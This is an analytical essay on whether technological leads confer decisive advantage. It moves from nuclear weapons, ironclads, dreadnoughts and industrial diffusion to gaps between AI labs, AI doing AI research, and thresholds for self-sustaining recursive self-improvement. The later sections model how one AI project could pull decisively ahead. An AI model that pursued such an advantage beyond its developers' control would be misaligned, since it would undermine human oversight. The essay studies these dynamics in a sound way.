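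American nuclear superiority was probably greatest after the monopoly ended. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 369 American warheads and five Soviet ones in 1950, and 3,057 American and 200 Soviet warheads in 1955. The American stockpile's total explosive power grew nearly 700-fold between 1949 and 1955, largely because of the hydrogen bomb, and the United States acquired jet bombers to carry it.

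By the mid-1950s the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial country, but the Soviet Union could have destroyed many western European cities and perhaps a few American ones in return. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, notes that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical advance, including the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles, so the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

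### Ironclads

Sudden advances in warships also failed to bring lasting dominance, in this case because a rival quickly caught up. In 1859 France launched the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going warship with iron armour. Britain, which had the world's largest wooden fleet, launched the bigger and faster *Warrior* thirteen months later. Grace lists *Warrior* as a jump in ship size, but not a robust one. Armour wasn't entirely new either, since France had used slow armoured gun platforms against a Russian fort in 1855.

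The first major battle between an ironclad and wooden warships took place at Hampton Roads, Virginia, during the American Civil War. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* rammed and sank one large Union warship and set another on fire. Most shots that hit the *Virginia*'s armour bounced off, and only two men died aboard it, compared with about 240 Union sailors on the two ships.

The Union's ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night. The two ships fought for several hours the next day without seriously damaging each other. The Union had known that the Confederates were building an ironclad and had hurried to finish the *Monitor*, so the *Virginia* was dominant for a single afternoon. The *Virginia* never broke the Union's naval blockade, and two months later its crew blew it up to keep it from being captured.

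The Battle of Hampton Roads gives some support to Kokotajlo's claim that one ironclad could have defeated a whole fleet of older ships. Under Lanchester's square law, a single ship must be 3,600 times as effective as each of its opponents to match 60 of them. But if their shots can't pierce its armour, their numbers hardly matter, and it can sink them one at a time for as long as its fuel and ammunition last.

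The old fleet would have to stay within reach, though. At the *Virginia*'s rate of two ships in an afternoon, sinking 60 would take a month, and the ships could scatter or retreat into shallow water. The *Virginia* couldn't get close enough to finish off a third Union ship that had run aground. Armour also didn't protect a ship completely. At the battle of Lissa in 1866, which Austria won with fewer ironclads than Italy, the wooden Austrian battleship *Kaiser* rammed an Italian ironclad, fought others at close range and escaped with heavy damage.

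Kokotajlo is therefore probably right that an ironclad could have beaten any older fleet that stood and fought, but one ship couldn't have controlled the seas. Being first didn't give France control of them either. The ironclad made both French and British wooden fleets obsolete, so both countries had to build new ones. Britain had more shipyards and more iron, and by the late 1860s it had the stronger ironclad fleet.

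### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain itself made the next famous leap with HMS *Dreadnought*, which it completed in December 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, whereas earlier battleships usually had four of that size, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It was only slightly heavier than earlier battleships, so whether it counts as a jump depends on whether we measure heavy guns or size. Japan and the United States were already planning similar ships. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the design through, thought other countries would soon build such ships anyway and wanted Britain to be first.

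Kokotajlo's claim about the ironclads seems clearly too strong when applied to the *Dreadnought*. The *Dreadnought* could fire eight of its heavy guns to one side, as many as two older battleships combined, but those ships could still damage it.

Two battles in the Black Sea, in November 1914 and May 1915, also came close to a real test. The *Goeben*, a fast German-built ship of the *Dreadnought*'s generation with ten 11-inch guns, fought older Russian battleships. Both times the Russians hit it and it used its speed to escape. The *Goeben* had thinner armour than a battleship, and its opponents were among the best of the old type. The *Dreadnought* might therefore have done better, but it wouldn't have beaten an entire fleet.

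Britain had about twice as many older battleships as Germany, but the dreadnought design made those ships much less valuable. Germany completed its first dreadnought in 1909. When war began in 1914, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17 or 18, a ratio of roughly 1.6 to 1.

An invented example shows why a jump can shrink the lead of the country that makes it. A leader has 40 old ships and its rival has 20. The leader invents a new type worth ten old ships and builds three a year. The rival starts a year later and builds two a year.

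| Years since the invention | Leader's new ships | Rival's new ships | Ratio of total strength |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 24 | 14 | 1.75 |

The leader's advantage peaks after one year and is gone after four. From then on the leader is relatively weaker than it would have been without the invention, because the ratio of the two countries' strength moves towards 1.5, the ratio of their building rates. If the leader could have built five new ships for every one its rival built, the jump would have left it permanently further ahead.

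A leader may have too few new weapons to use its advantage before its rival gets them too. After one year the leader has three new ships, which may be too few to blockade a coast or protect its trade while it attacks. After four years it has twelve, but its rival has six. The United States had a similar problem with the atomic bomb. While it had a monopoly, it had too few bombs to force a surrender, and by the time it had thousands, the Soviet Union could retaliate.

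## How do rivals catch up, and can a leader prevent it?

Germany completed its first dreadnought about three years after Britain, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States. Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer, but the United States had overtaken Britain by 1913. Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion, and the slower it is, the more a leader can gain from steady progress alone.

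### Channels of diffusion

The easiest way to get a new technology is usually to buy it. Ngāpuhi's enemies bought muskets from European traders, and Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery from several European countries. But a buyer gets only the product, and may depend on the seller for ammunition and spare parts.

A buyer may also learn how to make a product by taking it apart, which is called reverse engineering. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids in East Asia. The Soviet Union kept them, and its engineers dismantled one and copied it piece by piece. Their version first flew in May 1947, less than five years after the original. Even with a whole aircraft to copy, they had to redo many calculations because American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet factories made it in millimetres.

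Spies can steal a design, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos. Skilled workers who move abroad bring tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, such as what to adjust when a machine keeps snapping the thread.

Rivals can catch up by discovering a technology independently, and it helps them to know that it is possible. China sold porcelain to Europe for about two centuries while Europeans failed to work out how to make it. In 1708 experimenters in Dresden found their own method. Four years later a French Jesuit in China described the Chinese method in a letter home, so the secret would probably not have lasted much longer even without the Dresden discovery.

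### Britain's export bans

Under British law from 1719, anyone who recruited skilled workers to practise their trade abroad risked a £100 fine and three months in prison. A worker who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalty for recruiters to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited. It banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen in 1774, and in the 1780s it extended the ban to models, plans and many of the tools used in ironmaking.

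The most famous person to evade these laws was Samuel Slater. He had served his apprenticeship under a partner of Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769. In 1789 Slater sailed to the United States without telling the authorities his trade, and he took no drawings with him. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had already bought copies of Arkwright's machines, but they were of little use to him because nobody understood them well enough to get them working properly. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton in Pawtucket, about 20 years after Arkwright's first water-powered mill opened.

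Weaving spread in a similar way. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorised what he could of their power looms. He and the mechanic Paul Moody had a working loom by 1814. In 1799 the Lancashire machine builder William Cockerill settled in what is now Belgium, where his family built one of the largest engineering works in Europe. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

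Britain's bans on the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery were hard to enforce. Officials at the docks couldn't easily tell a spinner from a farm labourer, and smugglers could take a machine apart and ship the pieces separately. Foreign employers offered high wages, and British machine makers wanted foreign customers. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the restrictions on machinery in 1843, after licensing many exports for nearly two decades.

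It is hard to say how long the bans delayed Britain's rivals. They may have set back American spinning by a few years, since Brown had to wait for someone like Slater. In France they probably made little difference. The French government had been recruiting British textile specialists since the 1750s, yet by Allen's count France had only four mills of Arkwright's type in the late 1780s, when Britain had about 150. If Allen is right that the machines were unprofitable where wages were low, French manufacturers had little reason to copy them. In that case, the bans would look more successful than they were, because France would have lagged even without them.

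### Japan from 1853 to 1905

Japan's rulers had tightly restricted foreign contact since the 1630s, and the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade there. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan agreed the next year. One of its domains, Saga, had already used a Dutch book to learn how to cast iron cannon, but Japan had nothing to match the steamers.

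Japan quickly acquired some Western naval technology and training. Dutch instructors opened a naval school in Nagasaki in 1855, and in 1860 a Japanese crew, with American help, took a Dutch-built steamer across the Pacific. These gains did little for Japan's defences. British ships burned much of the city of Kagoshima in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed the coastal guns at Shimonoseki the following year.

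Larger changes came after 1868, when rebels overthrew Japan's government. The new government abolished the separate domains, introduced conscription and ended the samurai's monopoly on military service. It sent many of its leaders on a long tour of the United States and Europe, and in the mid-1870s it employed about 500 foreign experts at a time. French and later German officers trained the army, and British officers trained the navy.

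When Japan fought China in 1894, both countries had modern warships. China had two German-built battleships that were much larger than any Japanese ship. But the Chinese fleet that did most of the fighting was short of good ammunition, and China's other regional fleets mostly stayed out of the war. Japan won, and China paid an indemnity worth roughly four times the Japanese government's yearly revenue. Japan spent most of the indemnity on its armed forces.

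The Japanese navy sank or captured most of a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic at Tsushima in May 1905, and lost only three torpedo boats. Japan won this victory 52 years after Perry's arrival, but it still had not caught up with the leading industrial countries. British yards had built all its battleships, and it paid for much of the war with loans from London and New York. Russia also had to supply its army over a single railway several thousand kilometres long.

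Japan later learned to build such ships itself. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), Japan bought particular foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and then improved on them. A British yard built the battlecruiser *Kongō* for Japan, delivering it in 1913, and Japanese yards built its three sister ships.

Britain was willing to help Japan because it wanted a counterweight to Russia, and the two countries had been allies since 1902. If Britain had refused, Japan could have bought from France, Germany or the United States, as it had before. No single country controlled the technology, so none could keep Japan from getting it.

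### Money, organisation and complexity

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Innovations that demand a lot of both should spread slowly. The war of 1894 fits this theory well, since China could afford the ships but hadn't changed the organisation around them.

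Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives two examples of how much organisation matters. In the mid-nineteenth century, all the European powers gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct armies quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and mostly wanted aircraft to spot targets for those ships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a floating airfield. An inventor can therefore lose its lead by using its invention badly, even if rivals don't copy it quickly.

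Horowitz also expects technologies with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military ones, because companies everywhere have a reason to develop and sell them. Merchants wanted railways for freight, and the dense networks they paid for made it hard for any country to keep an advantage in moving troops.

Gilli and Gilli think that most writers, including Horowitz, underestimate how hard it has become to copy the equipment itself. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every part has to work with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. In some jet engines, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can cause serious problems.

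Copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator already has the industry to use what it learns and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Gilli and Gilli argue that both conditions have become rarer. As they wrote in The Washington Post, a country can't exploit stolen secrets without first building an advanced industrial and scientific base. The Soviet atomic project fits this, since espionage saved it only a year or two. Gilli and Gilli also point out that if copying were easy, states would have little reason to pay for innovation.

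"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares Germany's imitation of the *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter designed to be hard to detect on radar. Germany needed about three years. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, even though Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of American data.

The two cases in this comparison differ in the kind of technology as well as the period. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth came from new research. It suggests guided weapons as a better modern equivalent, and China seems to have had more success with those than with stealth. Military technology may still be getting more complex, but two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of complexity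 from the effect of needing new research.

The long lead in stealth also looks less secure than it did. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli respond to Robert Farley's point that China was behind the United States but ahead of every other country. China has since produced the J-20 in large numbers and flown newer stealth designs. Outsiders can't easily tell how good these aircraft are, but China's 12-year delay clearly didn't become permanent.

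### Electricity in Britain and Russia

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) study general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing. These technologies keep improving, are used in most of the economy and depend on advances in many related fields. Ding and Dafoe argue that they change military power slowly, through many separate applications and through higher industrial output, and that they favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

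Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, not the death rays people expected in the 1880s and 1890s. Adopting these took decades. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but didn't fully integrate it for another 15 years, partly because senior officers feared it would weaken their authority aboard ship. Armed forces also competed with private firms for skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

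Ding and Dafoe test the theory by comparing Britain with Russia, which was also a great power but produced far less electricity per person. The Russian military knew electricity was important, and it paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised companies. It was good at some applications, and its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry couldn't replace them.

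At Tannenberg in August 1914, Germany destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 soldiers. Russian units lacked the equipment and trained people to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. Germany's better railways and poor coordination between the Russian generals also contributed, so electricity explains only part of the defeat.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia was weak in electricity simply because it was poor and its military was badly run. Submarines appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses, and Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than it was in electricity. In 1912 it launched the first submarine designed to lay mines, and in the Baltic its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships, compared with 15 for British submarines.

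The check is useful but imperfect, because a narrow industrial base held back submarines too, though apparently by less. Russia had ordered diesel engines for the *Bars* class from Germany, and when the war stopped delivery, many of the boats went to sea with much weaker ones. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that electricity is a single case.

### Where the theories conflict

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about whether technologies with many civilian uses help rivals catch up. Horowitz thinks that if commercial AI proves useful to armed forces, it could spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States, China and others. Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to preserve or widen existing gaps if the strongest military power also has the strongest civilian industry.

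This disagreement is partly about what counts as adoption. By 1904 Russia had electric mines and had used radio jamming in battle, so in one sense its armed forces had adopted electricity. But Ding and Dafoe would not count owning a few devices as adoption. A technology can therefore spread fast by Horowitz's standard and slowly by theirs. Widespread use is usually the better measure for the balance of power, although even one copied atomic bomb can matter a great deal.

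Gilli and Gilli treat long experience as an advantage that newcomers find very hard to copy. In Horowitz's theory, experience can also be a handicap, because the navy that is best at using battleships has the most to lose when carriers replace them. Both claims can be true if experience helps a country design weapons but makes it slower to change how it fights.

Russia's failure to electrify its armed forces in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries fits less well with Gilli and Gilli's view that imitation was fairly easy in that period. They could reply that they were writing about industrialised countries copying particular weapons, and Russia did succeed with submarines. If so, the number of other industries a technology depends on may matter more than the century in which it was invented.

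### The 2019 exchange about hoarding

All these theories assume that leaders trade with the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's 2019 model, the leading AI project instead keeps its discoveries to itself. Christiano objected that such a project would forgo the income it needs to keep up.

Suppose a hoarder's secrets make each dollar it spends on research three times as productive as a rival's. If both start with the same budget, and sales double the rival's budget every year while the hoarder's stays flat, then after two years the rival is getting more research done, by four to three.

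Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would favour the leader, because the rest of the world would leak more than a single company. Christiano doubted that protection from spies is usually worth the loss of trade. He also thought a project with such valuable secrets could take over simply by selling its products, but Kokotajlo expected governments to tax, nationalise or copy it first.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI, was the reader who suggested selling the use of an AI without revealing how it works. He agreed with Christiano that hoarding would be expensive. Dai thought that if AI sped up growth as much as Kokotajlo supposed, at least a tenth of world output might go into AI research, and not even Google could pay for its share without earning money in the short term. But a company that sold only a service could earn that money and still restrict customers' use of its AI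 for AI research. Kokotajlo accepted this and offered an alternative, a secret, tax-funded government project.

History partly supports Wei Dai's suggestion. Chinese potters sold porcelain to Europe for generations without revealing how they made it. Cotton goods made up nearly half of Britain's exports by about 1830, and the cloth revealed little about the machines that made it. Britain lost its secrets mainly through people who had worked in its mills or visited them. A company that sells an AI service would also risk losing secrets through its staff, and its product may reveal more than cloth does, since competitors can train their own systems on its answers.

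The American stealth programme is a good example of what Kokotajlo had in mind. The US Air Force began flying the F-117 operationally in 1983 and didn't admit it existed until 1988. Taxpayers funded the aircraft, which earned no income. The American lead even survived the loss of an F-117 over Serbia in 1999, which gave other countries a chance to study the wreckage. The Manhattan Project also shows that a state can pay for secrecy, although that lead lasted only four years.

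But both projects could draw on the world's largest economy, most of which traded normally. Russia's experience with electricity is closer to Christiano's warning, because its military had money for research but couldn't buy a whole electrical industry. Japan's long isolation before 1853 is a more extreme example. The cases therefore support Kokotajlo's reply when a government runs a secret project within a rich, open economy, and Wei Dai's when a company needs to stay ahead for only a few years. They give little reason to think that a project cut off from trade could stay ahead for long.

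### When a gradual lead lasts

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model of catching up. The leader's technology grows at a rate g, and the follower improves by closing the gap at a rate c. If T is the leader's level and A is the follower's, the follower gains c(T − A) a year, which as a share of its own level is c(T/A − 1). The ratio between them stops changing when the follower grows as fast as the leader, so that c(T/A − 1) = g. The capability ratio therefore settles at

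T/A = 1 + g/c

The time lead is then ln(1 + g/c)/g.

| Leader's growth rate (g) | Rate of copying (c) | Capability ratio | Time lead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% a year | 10% a year | 1.5 | 8 years |
| 5% a year | 2% a year | 3.5 | 25 years |
| 50% a year | 10% a year | 6 | 3.6 years |
| 50% a year | 100% a year | 1.5 | 10 months |

In this model, the follower never fully catches up by copying, but the leader can't keep increasing its relative advantage. If progress becomes ten times as fast but copying doesn't speed up, the leader-to-follower ratio rises from 1.5 to 6. If copying speeds up just as much, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the time lead shrinks to a tenth of its original length. Kokotajlo and Davidson were in effect disagreeing about which of these two cases to expect.

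The speed of copying varies, and the historical cases suggest what slows it. Copying is slow when the technology depends on many industries and on tacit knowledge, as with jet engines and electrification. It is also slow when followers have little reason to adopt the technology, like the French cotton manufacturers, or can't reorganise to use it. In the second case, the lead may vanish once followers change their minds. Japan, for example, defeated the Russian fleet at Tsushima only 37 years after the overthrow of its old government.

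The leader also has to keep improving, because if g falls to zero, the ratio drifts back to 1 no matter how slowly rivals copy. And the leader has to adopt its own inventions, which Britain failed to do with the aircraft carrier.

Secrecy works best when one actor controls every source of the technology and only a few people understand it. Even then, rivals may discover it for themselves. When several countries have the technology, as with nineteenth-century machinery or warships, a ban by one mostly sends buyers to the others. Today's export controls on AI chips likewise slow a rival only until it can get comparable chips elsewhere or make its own.

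## How large are the leads in AI, and what could they become?

Export controls on AI chips protect an American lead that is probably a few months long. Researchers can estimate the lead by comparing closed models, which companies only sell access to, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The delay between a closed model and an equally good open-weight one therefore roughly measures how far the leaders are ahead of China and of anyone else who can afford the computers to run an open-weight model.

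### Between two and seven months

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average delay at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the delay had averaged four months since January.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release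 in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The true time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which can't be known until it gets there. The two are equal if both sides move steadily along the same path, but AI scores rise in steps. Edwards and Emberson's average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the open models were four months behind by this measure, but the gap they had to close had taken OpenAI twice as long.

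The size of the lead also depends on the index. Raschka used a scale that stays fixed over time, on which Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 to 337. On another index from the company behind that scale, Fable 5.2 leads by 65 to 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That index recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

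Leads also differ between skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts these models' lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

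AISI warns that these results can't be generalized to other abilities. It also doesn't treat them as a forecast, because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen. The caution seems justified. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months in October, by which time the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported that in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

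The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026) gives Elo ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, only 22 points separated Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, so voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind the leader and would win about 39% of votes against it. These votes probably miss differences on tasks too hard for voters to judge.

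### What a few months are worth

The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, under the formula for a constant delay, a four-month lead is a factor of 2 and a twelve-month lead is a factor of 8. The last column of the table shows the factors for the same leads if progress became twice as fast and followers stayed the same number of months behind.

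| Time lead | Ratio of task lengths if they double every 4 months | If they double every 2 months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 6.5 months | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 |

A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 67% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a model with an eight-hour horizon. On one-hour tasks, the figures would be 94% and 89%. If answers are easy to check, the owner of the weaker model could catch up on both kinds of task by running it twice.

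In other work, a twofold difference in task length could decide the outcome. For example, only the better model might be able to find a way into an enemy's command network. The number of copies each side can run also matters, and a ratio of task lengths doesn't include it. So nobody knows which value of m, the measure of how decisive superiority is, would suit a contest between AI systems.

When progress is this fast, a jump of even one year can have large effects. A model that arrived a full year ahead of trend would have a time horizon eight times as long as expected, yet it would fall far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. It is unclear whether the models of April 2026 were even that far ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that the latest models were a sudden jump, citing an early-2025 forecast that the best score on a software-engineering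 test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which turned out to be roughly right. But the test measures software engineering rather than hacking, and its scores can't exceed 100%, so it couldn't register a very large jump.

### Abilities that leaders hold back

These delays are all measured between publicly released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

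The main reason for such limits is safety. AISI regards the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can withdraw an open model or stop its users from removing its safeguards. The limits are also a mild form of hoarding, since they keep a dangerous ability from rivals and make it harder to copy through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

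Companies reveal a lot even when they restrict a model. In his analysis for Forethought, Davidson cites OpenAI's o1, an early model that could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

Chip controls restrict what rivals can build. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. That delay corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in the length of tasks the models can complete. The lead in results is much smaller than the lead in computing power, partly because Chinese companies use their chips efficiently and can learn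 from American models.

They have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has tightened its rules on such rentals, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Together with stronger defences against distillation, this could stretch the delay to nine months. The delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only 93 days, but a chip shortage would probably take some time to affect finished models.

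China is trying to replace American chips with its own. This looks difficult, since Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs up to 50 quadrillion. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back most. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cheap power can't make up for a lack of chips. Chinese researchers haven't come home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

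Instead of enlarging its lead, a leader might use it to slow AI development down. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they can slow down. Amodei warns that if they slowed by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer.

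### AI that does AI research

The measured leads have stayed at a few months for more than two years. They could matter far more if the leader's AI sped up the leader's own research and nobody else's. Each advance would then speed up the next and, as with the two cars on the motorway ramp, the leader would pull away as it accelerated.

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research its AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

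These figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and another rated how automated they were. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact number deserves little weight.

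Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of the work AI does. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes its research as significantly faster with AI, but the company didn't yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. If AI made a quarter of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only a third faster. The slowest remaining step sets the pace, and The Decoder identifies that step at Anthropic as human review of code.

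Anthropic shares much of this acceleration with its competitors, because it sells Claude and they have AI about as good. Only the part that comes from unreleased models, or from knowing better how to use them, widens its lead. For now, AI-driven research seems to speed up Anthropic and its competitors together more than it favors one of them. That could change if a company kept its best research AI for itself, though it would lose sales by doing so.

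### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. They model algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, released in 2019, has since fallen about 700-fold, halving roughly every nine months.

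Three numbers decide what happens in the basic version of the model:

- a is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency is already 1% higher, leaving aside any help from AI.
- b is the percentage by which that flow rises when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when efficiency rises by 1%.

Progress accelerates on its own if

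a + b × c > 1

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so a burst of progress gradually dies down. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers and b rises to 1, the total is 1.2, and each improvement makes the next ones come faster in percentage terms. Economists have found that a is well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, because good ideas become harder to find. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's help with research.

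Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it has been rising lately. Even 9% may be too high, because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and engineering is only part of research. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 17 points between early 2025 and April 2026, which at 9% a point would have made research more than four times as productive, but Anthropic doesn't believe its research productivity has even doubled.

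A note for METR (2026) by two of the same researchers describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee one, because shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could bring the total back below 1. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. In that case its owner would have a large lead on research benchmarks but a much smaller one in military and industrial capability.

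Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects friction to grow too, because adding agents and computing power leads to more repetition and waste. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

If the threshold is real, the leader would probably cross it only a few months before its closest rivals, and could accelerate alone only during those months. Whether that would be long enough to gain a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI improves after the threshold. Bostrom makes much the same comparison between the leader's lead and the length of the takeoff.

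### Could a country grow its way to dominance?

Davidson's 2025 analysis for Forethought applies the same idea of feedback to whole economies. At present, a country that produces more can't simply turn the extra output into more workers. With AI and robots that can do all human work, it could. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce still more output. Davidson represents this with the equation

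Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.05, so that they begin by growing at 10% and 5% a year:

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
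|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

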